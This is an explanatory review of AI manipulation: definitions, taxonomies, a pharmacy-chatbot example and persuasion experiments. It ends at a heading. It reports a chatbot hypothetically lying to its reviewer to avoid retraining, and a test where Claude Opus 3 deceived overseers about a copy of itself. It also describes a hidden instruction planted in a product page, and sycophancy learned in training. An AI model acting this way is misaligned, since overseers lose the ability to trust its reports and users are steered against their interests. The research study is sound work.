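# Manipulation by AI systems: the kinds of risk and how each is studied

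## What manipulation is, and how AI systems could do it

An AI system, such as a chatbot, manipulates people when it influences what they believe or do by bypassing their judgement. Someone may set the system up to do this, or it may happen without anyone intending it. Researchers take their definitions of manipulation from moral philosophy and their tests mostly from experimental psychology and machine-learning research. Nearly all of the work concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to write by processing vast amounts of text.

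*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), by a group based mainly at Google DeepMind, gives three reasons to study manipulation by chatbots separately from manipulation by people. A chatbot can change its approach in response to each thing the user writes. Long conversations allow shifts too small for the user to notice. There are also so many conversations that people review hardly any of them.

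Suppose a woman asks a pharmacy's chatbot whether a certain supplement would help her sleep. The chatbot tells her how small the benefit has been in trials so far, warns that the supplement can interact with the blood-pressure tablets she mentioned, and adds that a cheaper brand contains the same ingredient. She thinks it over and buys a bottle.

In a second version of the conversation, the woman has mentioned that her mother has dementia. The reply now opens with what poor sleep does to an ageing brain, follows with a question about whether she wants her children to go through what she is going through, and ends with a reminder that the discount expires at midnight. She buys the same bottle. Every statement in this frightening reply could be true, including the one about the discount.

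King (2026) draws a similar contrast in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, written for Google DeepMind, but in that example the factual conversation improves the person's health and the frightening one damages it. When the purchase is the same either way, only the method differs, and the definitions have to specify that method.

### The terms

Influence is the broadest term, and El-Sayed and colleagues place coercion, exploitation and persuasion under it at the same level. Coercion means leaving someone no acceptable option except the one the coercer wants, typically by a threat. Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion is any influence, fair or unfair, that aims to change a person's beliefs or behaviour and that the person could in principle resist. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) uses "persuasion"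 only for the fair kind. The broad sense is more convenient for experiments, since a change of mind looks the same on a questionnaire whatever caused it.

Persuasion can be rational or manipulative. Rational persuasion gives a person reasons and evidence that they can inspect and reject, while manipulation bypasses or impairs their reasoning. Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is one kind of manipulation. The frightening reply would also be deceptive if the discount did not expire at midnight.

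El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that fair persuasion and manipulation are easier to distinguish in theory than in a transcript. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. Because one conversation can mix the two, it often makes more sense to classify individual tactics than whole conversations. Researchers use the term "manipulative cue" for an identifiable tactic of manipulation, such as an appeal to guilt or false urgency.

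Nudging is harder to classify. The term comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, and it means arranging the setting in which people choose so that they tend to choose better, without forcing them. Nutrition labels are nudges, and so is putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria. Susser and colleagues regard the label as fair because it helps people reflect, and the fruit placement as plausibly manipulative because it relies on a bias that people do not notice. Defenders of nudging answer that something has to go at eye level. Similarly, a chatbot has to list some product first. But the fact that some influence is unavoidable does not justify influencing people deliberately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) illustrates this with a packed subway car, where passengers cannot help bumping into each other, but this does not excuse a man who uses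 the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

The working definition of manipulation as influence that bypasses or impairs reasoning is usable but imprecise. Taken literally, "bypasses" covers little beyond subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, because flattery and guilt trips work through a person's deliberation. If it means any non-rational influence, it covers even dressing up for a job interview. "Impairs" is a better criterion, but it requires an account of what counts as impairment. Philosophers have proposed several, and three of them recur in the research on AI.

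### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, which means intentionally and covertly steering someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how they decide. Influence is hidden when the person is unaware of it and could not easily notice it by trying to work out what was influencing them. This explains why people who later discover it feel tricked.

The account fits systems that rely on personal data. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report, based on internal Facebook documents, that the company could detect when teenagers felt insecure. Facebook said it never used the information to target advertisements. An advertiser who timed an offer to such a moment would count as a manipulator even if every word of the advertisement were true, because the teenager would not know why it had appeared then.

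Guilt-tripping is a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* uses an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, but her father, Mike, thinks it is too dangerous. Over a weekend he keeps telling her that "your mother and I will be sick with fear", knowing how guilty this will make her feel, and she cancels. Most people would call this manipulation, even though Janice may know exactly what her father is doing.

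In response to such cases, Susser and colleagues say they suspect that open guilt-trippers are usually trying to be covert and failing. They also hold that an influence a person knows about becomes one more thing for that person to weigh. Their reply fits some guilt-trippers, but not Mike, who doesn't try to hide what he is doing.

Klenk makes a more general objection. Suppose a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it. If manipulation requires an unaware victim, the salesman did not manipulate this buyer, even though he acted exactly as he would have if the buyer hadn't noticed. The requirement also makes it tempting to ask victims to be more alert and to educate the public, when it might be better to restrain the salesmen. Susser and colleagues can answer part of this objection, since they also write that the attempt at covertness is what matters, so a failed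 attempt would still count, but Mike remains a counterexample either way.

It is also unclear what must be hidden for an AI system's influence to count as manipulation. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, lists three candidates: the intended result, the psychological mechanism, and how the message was produced. If hiding how the message was produced is enough, any unlabelled AI-written advice would be manipulative, even if the advice is sound.

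### Faulty mental states

In 1996, Robert Noggle proposed that manipulation is the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires, emotions or other mental states fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice at hand. Shakespeare's Iago, who makes Othello jealous without grounds, is the model case. The pharmacy chatbot also fits well. Its reply fixes the woman's attention on dementia when she had asked about sleep, and provokes a fear far out of proportion to anything a bottle of pills could change.

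On this account, manipulation can be open, so guilt trips can count. Whether Mike manipulates Janice depends on whose standards apply. In the 1996 version, manipulators try to induce a state that they themselves regard as faulty. Mike, in Barnhill's story, thinks it right for Janice to feel extremely guilty, so he believes he is correcting her and does not count as manipulating her. Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, judge the fault objectively, so for them Mike manipulates Janice if her guilt is in fact excessive. The choice matters a good deal for AI because it is doubtful that an AI system has any standards of its own to violate (the wider problem of intent is discussed with the sorting of cases).

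The account handles nagging worst. A teenager who asks for a new phone forty times, until the parent gives in, plants no false belief and arouses no misplaced emotion. Noggle (2025), in *Manipulation*, has since widened the theory to cover such pressure. On the newer version, which Noggle calls the Mistake Account, manipulation works by inducing a mistake, and acting against one's own better judgement counts as a mistake, as a false belief does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this is convincing. An obvious worry is that a parent who buys the phone to get some peace may have sensibly judged that peace was worth the money, and so made no mistake.

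### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk's own definition focuses on the influencer. Someone manipulates when they aim to get another person to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregard whether that method shows the person any reasons there may be for doing so. Under this definition, Klenk counts Mike as a manipulator without deciding what was hidden or how much guilt is too much.

Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, later renamed carelessness "indifference", because manipulators often take great care. He also restated the aim as a function, so that an influence can qualify without any human intention behind it. His example is the algorithm that picks the next video on YouTube. Its function is to keep people watching, and it selects videos without regard to whether they offer the viewer any reason to watch. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation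 Theories* (2024), an essay in the same series, adds the example of a website designer who only wants to make a good page. The designer lets software test variants and automatically adopt the most effective one, which turns out to trick visitors. Theories that require a manipulator with bad intentions cannot easily account for this case.

The drawback of Klenk's view is its breadth. Parents who make a game of getting a small child into a coat count as manipulating the child because they choose the game for its effectiveness, even though they care about the child's reasons for wearing a coat. Well-meaning nudgers also count as manipulators, and coercion may count as a form of manipulation. Klenk accepts these results by treating "manipulation" as a morally neutral word and asking separately when it is wrong. He also concedes that the view risks classing too many generative AI systems as manipulative.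 This breadth may be less of a problem when the view is applied to machines than to parents. Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards for both deception and manipulation than people ordinarily apply to each other.

Which of these accounts a researcher adopts affects what they look for. Klenk imagines a digital health assistant that draws on a user's purchase history and tells the user, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal". A researcher looking for hidden influence would ask whether the user knows about the purchase data, and might not count the shaming as manipulation because it is open. One following Noggle would ask whether shame is a fitting response to a meal. On Klenk's view, the sentence alone reveals little about whether it is manipulative, so the researcher would examine how the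 system came to produce it and whether anything in its design favours showing people reasons over getting results.

Some philosophers, such as Shlomo Cohen, doubt that any definition of manipulation will cover every case. For applied work, Barnhill advises naming the feature of the influence that prompted the complaint and asking whether that kind of influence is a problem. Counting manipulative cues in a model's replies comes close to this approach.

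### Process harm and outcome harm

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm is the wrong done by using a manipulative method, whether or not it succeeds. Outcome harm is the damage that follows when manipulation leads a person to believe or do something against their interest.

Suppose the woman sees through the scare about dementia and closes the window. There is no outcome harm, but the system has still used her fear for her mother to try to influence her. The philosopher Claudia Mills describes manipulators as people who take an interest in reasons only as "causal levers", and many philosophers think the wrong lies in treating a person as a device when one could have reasoned with her. If they are right, a failed attempt can still be wrong, because the wrong is complete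 before she decides anything.

Fair persuasion can lead to harm. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, a good argument for a nutritious meal persuades someone to serve it to a child, not knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. Manipulation can also have good results, as when a friend uses a guilt trip to stop someone returning to an abusive partner. Philosophers who think the friend still did something regrettable call manipulation a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an act, though weightier considerations may justify it.

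Not everyone accepts that manipulation is wrong in itself. Sophie Gibert argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right, so a failed attempt to scare someone would be objectionable only if it infringed such a right. Cohen thinks manipulation is not even typically bad, because so much of it eases awkwardness and insecurity in everyday social life. Akbulut and colleagues adopt the *pro tanto* view and hold that every case of manipulation involves process harm, whereas the EU's AI Act focuses mainly on outcomes.

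Their choice also makes practical sense, because before a company releases a model, its replies can be inspected but any harm to users has not happened yet. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure propensity and efficacy. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics under given conditions, and it is a proxy for process harm. Efficacy is how far the system's influence changes what people believe or do, and it is a proxy for outcome harm. Efficacy is the less exact proxy, because honest arguments also change minds, and a person whose mind has changed may be no worse off.

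### Where the tactics come from

A language model first learns to predict text, which leaves it able to imitate an honest pharmacist or a con artist. Developers then shape its behavior through further training, called post-training. In a common form, people or other programs score the model's replies, and the model learns to produce replies like those that scored well. If replies that tell people they are right score higher, the model becomes more sycophantic, meaning that it tends to flatter or agree with users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests.

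Whoever deploys the model usually adds a system prompt, instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user normally cannot see. A pharmacy might use it to keep replies short, or to have the model recommend the house brand and mention the discount every time.

The pharmacy may have asked for the reply about dementia in the system prompt, or post-training may have rewarded replies that led to a sale, without anyone intending to frighten customers. The woman reads the same words in either case, but rewriting the prompt would fix only the first problem, while the second requires changes to the training.

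Researchers have published several taxonomies of these risks. The table sorts the risks by lever, meaning whatever changes the person's mind. The exception is the last row, deliberate misuse, which is defined by who is behind the influence and can use any of the levers above it. The control condition in the first row is the comparison group in an experiment, which does not receive the influence being tested.

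| Thread | Lever | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | Reasons and factual claims, accurate or not | A change in belief compared with a control condition, and a check on whether the claims are true |
| Personalisation | What the system knows or infers about the individual | The same case put to similar people with and without the personal fit |
| Emotional exploitation | Fear, guilt, loneliness or attachment to the chatbot | The effect of emotional appeals on what users do next, and on their wellbeing over time |
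| Tactics learned in training | Habits such as flattery that post-training happened to reward | The model's behaviour before and after the training in question, with no instruction to manipulate |
| Slanted assistance | What an ordinary answer, summary or draft includes, omits or puts first | Many comparable outputs, set side by side to show a consistent tilt |
| Deliberate misuse | A person who directs the system to use any of the levers above | How readily the model complies, and how much it adds to what that person could do alone |

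## Deciding which kind of manipulation a case involves

People who complain about a chatbot rarely say how it influenced them. A customer might report only that a pharmacy's assistant talked her into buying an expensive bottle of pills. Whoever investigates has to work out what kind of case this is before choosing a test or a remedy. Five questions are usually enough to do this.

1. Whose goal does the influence serve? It may serve the user, the company that deployed the system, or an outsider who is misusing it. Sometimes nobody chose the goal, because training happened to reward a tactic. In principle a model could also pursue a goal of its own, such as avoiding retraining.
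2. What lever changes the person's mind?
3. How long does the influence last: one reply, one conversation or months of them?
4. Can the person see it?
5. Whom does it harm: the user, someone else or the public?

The goal usually determines who has to fix the problem, and the lever determines which experiment to run. The remaining answers affect how long the experiment must last, whether it is useful to ask participants what they noticed, and whose welfare to measure.

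### Incentives

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) deals with manipulation that no designer intended. It sorts possible definitions along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its score in training.

Researchers look for incentives with a causal influence diagram, which is a drawing of what affects what. A square stands for the system's decision, circles stand for facts about the world, and a diamond stands for the score. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, proved a simple rule for reading these diagrams. A diagram allows for an incentive to control some variable X exactly when arrows lead from the decision to X and from X to the score:

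decision → X → score

One example is a feed that picks posts to earn clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks, so the feed may earn more clicks by changing those opinions. For instance, if emotional users click more predictably, posts that stir up strong emotions will help the feed earn clicks later. The opinions the user held beforehand also affect clicks, but the choice of posts can't change them, so the feed has no incentive to control them.

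The diagram also suggests that designers could repair the problem by scoring the feed on the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions would no longer change the score, though showing people what they like still would. The repair fails if the designers train the prediction model on users the feed has already changed.

In the pharmacy example, the path would run from the reply, through the customer's fear, to the sale, provided that training rewards sales. The period over which training adds up the score also matters. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender cannot get someone addicted in a single step, so a system trained for long-run engagement has more opportunities to manipulate.

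A diagram of this kind shows that an incentive can exist, but not how strong it is or whether the system will learn to act on it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a video service that earns a point whenever the user watches. The user watches any video that suits their taste, which the service can infer, and any video that is addictive. Serving either kind earns a perfect score, so the score alone can't be used to predict which the service will learn to serve. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) recounts a simulation by Evans and Kasirzadeh in which a learning algorithm did act on such an incentive. Its early recommendations polarised users, which made its later ones succeed more consistently.

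Language models are harder to diagram. Carroll and colleagues knew of no work that had applied the diagrams to them, and it is often unclear what the circles should represent, since nobody can say exactly where a person's beliefs end and their preferences begin. A model can also learn to manipulate by imitating novels and web pages, without being rewarded for it.

### Intent without a mind

Carroll and colleagues use intent to distinguish a reliable pattern of behaviour from an accident, such as a chatbot frightening a customer once by chance. They say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Intent in this sense, they add, implies nothing about whether the system has a mind and does not absolve its designers. They concede that researchers have not agreed on how to measure it.

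Ward and colleagues propose a test under which, roughly, an agent intends an outcome if another action would have suited it just as well, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Alice waters her plants but wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends them to grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so its destruction was a side effect, even though he knew it would happen.

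Researchers could run this test on the pharmacy's chatbot without taking a view on what it feels. They would tell it that the customer has already bought the bottle and leave the rest of the conversation unchanged. If the chatbot stops talking about dementia but still warns her about her blood-pressure tablets, it was talking about dementia to make the sale. They could also have the customer say at the start that she is terrified of dementia. If the chatbot then recommends the bottle without first trying to frighten her, frightening her was a means to the sale.

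A negative result is harder to interpret. The behavioural test is guaranteed to match the agent's reasons only if the agent reliably adapts its behaviour to get the best score. A chatbot that keeps frightening a customer who has already paid may simply have failed to adapt.

Lawyers can look for intent outside the model. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests imputing it from the designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's aims or the foreseeable effects. For example, if an app's advertising promises "an actual emotional connection", one could treat the promise as a stated intention. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' idea to the design, so that an outcome is intentional if it is the reason the designers built the algorithm that way. Klenk's functional account doesn't require intent at all. These approaches help assign responsibility,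 but someone still has to test a particular model to find out whether it has learned to frighten people to make a sale.

### Covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues think influence probably has to be covert to count as manipulation. They class influence that people know about as persuasion if people accept it and coercion if they don't. On this view, Mike's guilt trip would be coercion if Janice saw through it and resented it. That seems wrong, because he didn't threaten her and she could still have gone to New York.

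Covertness is also hard to measure. Asking people whether a system tried to change their mind may prompt them to say yes. Users can also be unaware of different things, including how the system makes its choices, how its developers trained it, and the fact that it is running. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any one of these kinds of unawareness is the right test of covertness in every context.

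Measuring harm means comparing how a person fares with how they would have fared otherwise. The person's earlier self is a poor baseline, because people change anyway and many changes are good, as when someone learns from reading the news. Some researchers therefore estimate how people would have changed without the system. But a social media feed without its recommender could be a feed in random order, a feed in date order, or a competitor's feed, and the result may depend on which one is chosen. Treating all intentional influence as manipulation would avoid this problem, but it would also classify software as manipulative if it picks maths exercises to change what pupils believe about maths.

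### Sorting by mechanism

El-Sayed and colleagues start with six mechanisms by which a model persuades. They trace each to features of the model and rank the mechanisms by the risk of process harm.

| Mechanism | Some contributing features | Risk of process harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Fake expertise, posing as a human | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Fearmongering, gaslighting, threats | Higher |
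| Anthropomorphism | Saying "I", simulated feelings, a human name | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Flattery, mirroring, claims of shared interests | Intermediate |
| Alteration of the choice environment | Defaults, decoys, leaving out relevant facts | Intermediate |
| Personalisation | Remembering the user, adapting to their views or mood | Lower |

Personalisation ranks last because choosing good reasons to suit a person does not impair their reasoning. Someone in a hurry may want to hear that the train is faster. But personalisation can make the other mechanisms more effective, for example when a system tries to frighten someone prone to anxiety. El-Sayed and colleagues say that the ranking is "not an exact science" and invite others to contest it.

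They also identify eight kinds of harm: economic, physical, environmental, psychological, sociocultural, political, privacy, and autonomy. Advice about one area of life may cause harm in another. In one of their examples, a mental health chatbot persuades a user to avoid public spaces to reduce their anxiety attacks, and the user eventually quits their job.

Such chains of events are one reason El-Sayed and colleagues target mechanisms rather than outcomes. A developer cannot foresee what each user will do with a piece of advice. Counting calories helps one person reach a healthy weight and endangers another who is already underweight. People also agree more widely that gaslighting is wrong than they do about which outcomes are bad. Another reason is that companies had concentrated on outcomes, for example by forbidding content that encourages self-harm. El-Sayed and colleagues also expect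 that less manipulation will mean fewer bad outcomes, because people choose better when nothing interferes with their reasoning.

A developer who removes manipulative wording cannot assume that the model's influence has shrunk. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people discussed everyday questions with GPT-4o, which in some conditions had a hidden incentive to steer them. Shen and colleagues then scored the conversations with prompts from existing tools for detecting manipulation and rating persuasion. Eight of the nine scores had no significant relation to how far people's beliefs had moved, and the ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. This result is not an argument against targeting mechanisms, because a shift in belief isn't the same as harm, and process harm can occur without one.

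### Newer taxonomies

In their PUPPET taxonomy, Shen and colleagues first judge whether something is manipulation, then whether it is wrong. Influence looks more like manipulation the more hidden it is, the more it exploits a weakness and the more closely it targets the individual, though a case need not have all three features. Whether it is wrong depends on whose interests it serves, how vulnerable the person is, whether they can undo the result, and how much power the influencer has.

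*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a review of research on robots that adapt to their users, defines manipulation as steering people in ways that mainly serve the system or its designer. Under this definition, measuring influence is not enough to establish manipulation, because that also requires finding out what the user wanted.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides risks by source into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts manipulation under malicious use, next to cyberattacks, but the same chapter covers unintended effects, such as dependence on apps optimised for engagement. Dependence also appears under systemic risks, in a chapter on human autonomy, and manipulation that helps a model evade oversight belongs partly under malfunctions. Bengio and colleagues also report that research has shifted from misleading content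 broadcast at scale towards sycophancy and emotional exploitation, which fit least well under malicious use.

This division may suit governments, which need to know whom to regulate. It is less useful to someone investigating a complaint, because applying it requires knowing whose goal the influence served, which is often what the investigator is trying to find out.

### One supplement, several cases

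Suppose the woman asks the pharmacy's chatbot for something to help her sleep. It recommends a $60 supplement over a $15 brand with the same ingredient, claiming that the body absorbs the $60 one better. The pharmacy has instructed the chatbot, in its system prompt, to favour the $60 brand. The influence serves the company, works by argument and lasts for one conversation. The woman can see the argument but not the instruction, and she pays $45 more. A researcher would compare how often customers buy the $60 brand with and without the instruction, and check whether the claim about absorption is true, while the remedy is to remove the instruction.

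*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment close to this case. Participants chose an e-book to receive, and the researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When a chatbot only displayed sponsored books first, 26.8% of people chose one, compared with 61.2% when it was also instructed to persuade. Because the sponsored books were a random selection, their quality cannot explain the difference.

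Changing a single fact in the supplement case can change the kind of manipulation it involves. Suppose the chatbot uses the argument about absorption because the woman said last month that she distrusts cheap medicines. The case then involves personalisation, which can be tested by having the chatbot make the same recommendation to similar customers with and without access to the stored remark. If the remark makes the chatbot more persuasive, the pharmacy should limit what the chatbot stores. Checking the chatbot's facts would not help, because the claim about absorption could be true.

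If the chatbot instead warns her that every bad night damages her brain, it is manipulating her through fear. Researchers would compare this warning with a calm statement of the same facts and ask customers some days later how worried they still are. The remedy is to train or instruct the chatbot not to frighten people.

In another version of the case, the pharmacy's chatbot doesn't argue for any product. A customer asks for a list of sleep aids, and the chatbot includes the $60 brand but leaves out the $15 one. Every list leaves something out, so a single list proves little. An auditor would need hundreds of lists to see whether the chatbot omits the cheaper brand more often than its quality would explain. If it does, the pharmacy could set rules for what a list must contain.

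Suppose the pharmacy never gave the instruction, but the chatbot favours the $60 brand anyway. An investigator would ask the same questions of the model from before post-training and the model from after it. If only the later version favours the $60 brand, the developer has to change what training rewards. If both versions are neutral, the cause may be outside the model. The supplement's manufacturer might have hidden an instruction in a product page that the chatbot reads, in which case the pharmacy is a victim too. Testers would then plant similar instructions and count how often the chatbot follows them, and the pharmacy would need to filter what the chatbot reads.

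Manipulation that serves a goal of the model's own is the hardest kind to picture in a shop. The chatbot might tell the pharmacist who reviews its conversations that it never favours the $60 brand, to avoid retraining. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a somewhat similar test, in which researchers told Claude Opus 3 to defend its goal at all costs and it then claimed not to know how a copy of itself had ended up on another server. Because the researchers supplied the goal, the test shows that the model can deceive overseers, but not that it developed a goal of its own. Evidence of that would have to come from tests in which nobody supplies the goal. The remedy for this kind of manipulation is monitoring that does not rely on the model's own account.

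The influence can also serve the woman herself. She might have decided on the supplement, kept putting it off, and asked the chatbot to nag her. The main thing to check is whether the chatbot stops nagging when she tells it to.

The other two questions change what a study has to measure. If the recommendation came every night for six months, an experiment with a single conversation could miss most of the effect. If she bought the bottle for her mother, whose medicines interact with it, a survey of customers might record her as satisfied and miss the harm to her mother.

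The two schemes disagree about a further version of the case, in which the chatbot tells her that the pharmacy earns more on the $60 brand and that it will now try to scare her into buying it, and then does so. El-Sayed and colleagues would still class this as fearmongering, which they rank among the most harmful strategies, because their definition of manipulative output does not require concealment. For Carroll and colleagues, the influence is no longer covert, so it is persuasion if she accepts it and coercion if she doesn't. They could conclude that the announcement fixed the manipulation, whereas El-Sayed and colleagues would want the scare removed.

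The e-book experiment gives some reason to side with El-Sayed and colleagues about the remedy. When Salvi and colleagues warned participants that the chatbot would promote certain books and labelled those books as sponsored, 55.5% still chose one, not significantly fewer than the 61.2% who did so without a warning. This doesn't settle the definition, because the warned participants were not all aware in the sense that matters to Carroll and colleagues. When asked afterwards which books the chatbot had promoted, they scored only 35% on average. But if people still choose what a chatbot promotes after being given both a warning and labels, a pharmacy should not rely on an announcement.

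### When one app uses several levers

In a single message, a companion app might recall a man's divorce, tell him how well he is coping and offer him a paid plan with longer conversations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that once people see such a system as a friend, its apparent concern "can become a channel of influence". Classifying this message as only personalisation, emotional exploitation or sales talk would be arbitrary. Carroll and colleagues accept that manipulative practices are likely to occur together, and they list attributing effects as one of the main difficulties for experiments.

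But the threads classify levers, and an experimenter can vary each lever separately. The app has eight possible versions, because memory, flattery and the sales offer can each be present or absent. If users are assigned versions at random, comparing the four versions that flatter with the four that don't gives the average effect of flattery. The same data give the effects of memory and the offer. Shen and colleagues used this type of design, varying the hidden incentive and personalisation separately. Some people encountered a harmful incentive without personalisation, and others encountered personalisation without any hidden incentive.

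The techniques may also depend on each other. If flattery leads a user to buy the paid plan only when the app also remembers the user's divorce, the sale can't be divided into a part due to flattery and a part due to memory. The company would still learn that removing either one would be enough to prevent the sale.

A bigger obstacle is that only the company can switch features on and off in the real app. Outsiders can create fake users and compare the messages they receive, which shows what the app does but not how it affects people. They can also test an imitation on volunteers, but deliberately manipulating people raises ethical problems, and these tests are usually too short to study attachment to a companion, which can take months to develop. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* calls for long studies with proper comparison groups, because without them it is hard to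 separate the effects of a chatbot from those of the circumstances that led people to use it.

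## Measuring whether an AI system changes people's minds

To measure how persuasive an AI system is, researchers ask people how strongly they agree with a statement, have them talk to a chatbot, and ask again. The statement might be "The government should raise the tax on sugary drinks", which participants rate from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). The researchers randomly assign each participant to a chatbot that argues for the tax or to a control condition. The change in the control group's ratings is an estimate of how far ratings would have moved without the argument, so the researchers subtract it from the change in the other group's ratings.

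With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argues for the tax | 44 | 57 | +13 |
| Control | 46 | 48 | +2 |

The effect of the argument is 13 − 2 = 11 percentage points (pp). Comparing only the final ratings would give 57 − 48 = 9, because the people who heard the argument started, by chance, two points lower. Random assignment keeps such differences small when there are thousands of participants. Most researchers also adjust for the starting rating statistically, which corrects for these differences in much the same way as the subtraction.

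An average shift of 11 points could mean that everyone moved by 11 points, or that one person in five moved by 55 and the rest didn't move.

Chance also affects the results. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points and each group has 100 people, the margin of error is about 5.5 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 5.5 to 16.5 points. A sample that size is enough to show that the chatbot persuades people, but not to compare two chatbots whose effects differ by one point. Detecting a difference that small would take more than 6,000 people per group, which is why some of these experiments are very large.

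### What the control group rules out

The simplest control group fills in the questionnaire twice and does nothing in between. But the other participants spend ten minutes chatting with a machine, which may put them in a more agreeable mood or tire them out. An active control group also has a conversation, but on a neutral subject such as gardening, so the effects of chatting itself cancel out when the two groups are compared.

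An active control, such as a conversation about gardening, doesn't rule out every other explanation for a change in opinion about a tax. Talking about the tax makes people think about it, which could change their opinion by itself. Someone who has just read ten arguments for the tax can also guess which answer the researchers expect, and may give it to be polite.

Dropouts can also bias the comparison. If the people most annoyed by the chatbot close the window before the second questionnaire, those who remain will look more persuadable than the original group. Researchers can check how much this matters by counting every dropout as someone whose opinion did not change.

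### Training, prompting and the number of claims

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest experiments of this kind, published in *Science* in December 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss politics with one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 issues. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Fewer than 4% of participants dropped out after being assigned to a group, and the main results held when the researchers counted the dropouts as unpersuaded.

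A 200-word text by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people by 2.9 points more. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, so the advantage of conversation may depend on the model and how it conducts the conversation.

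Hackenburg and colleagues studied what makes one model more persuasive than another. Across all the models, larger ones were somewhat more persuasive, with a gain of 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training. But two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size and released about seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points. OpenAI had changed the post-training between them, and this apparently increased persuasiveness more than a hundredfold increase in computing power would be expected to.

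The researchers also post-trained models specifically to persuade. Fine-tuning a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round added 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. Training a separate model to predict how much each possible reply would change the listener's mind worked better. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that open-source models achieved without it. A version of Llama with only 8 billion parameters became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so a group without a large budget could probably build a persuasive chatbot too. For the big companies' own models, the gain was only 0.6 points, possibly because their draft replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

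Prompting mattered about as much. Models told only to be as persuasive as they could moved people by 8.3 points. Among models told to use a particular technique, those told to supply facts and evidence did best, moving people by 10.6 points, or 27% more. Two techniques with a good reputation among political scientists did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which argues from the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and exchanging personal experiences. That may reflect how well current models use these techniques as much as how well the techniques work.

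Because of these results, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Prompts that produced more claims generally persuaded more people, and each additional claim corresponded to an increase of about 0.3 points. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all experimental conditions.

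Many of the extra claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate 466,769 claims, after checking that its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of them accurate. But when the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, its figure fell from 78% to 62%. That version was also about 12.5 points less accurate than the older one. In *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, Scientific American quotes David Rand, a senior author of the study, as saying that a chatbot that runs out of accurate evidence "has to start grasping at straws".

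Falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of the demand for more claims. To test whether the falsehoods themselves persuaded people, Hackenburg and colleagues instructed one large model to make up information. It was no more persuasive than when it was instructed to use facts. This is a weak test, because the instruction made its claims only 2.5 points less accurate. Still, across all the conditions, inaccurate claims added nothing to persuasion beyond their contribution to the total number of claims.

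Finally, they estimated the effect of combining the best model, prompt and training with personal information about the user (personalisation itself contributed little, as a later section explains). The combination would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1 points. The AI would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

### Voters and candidates

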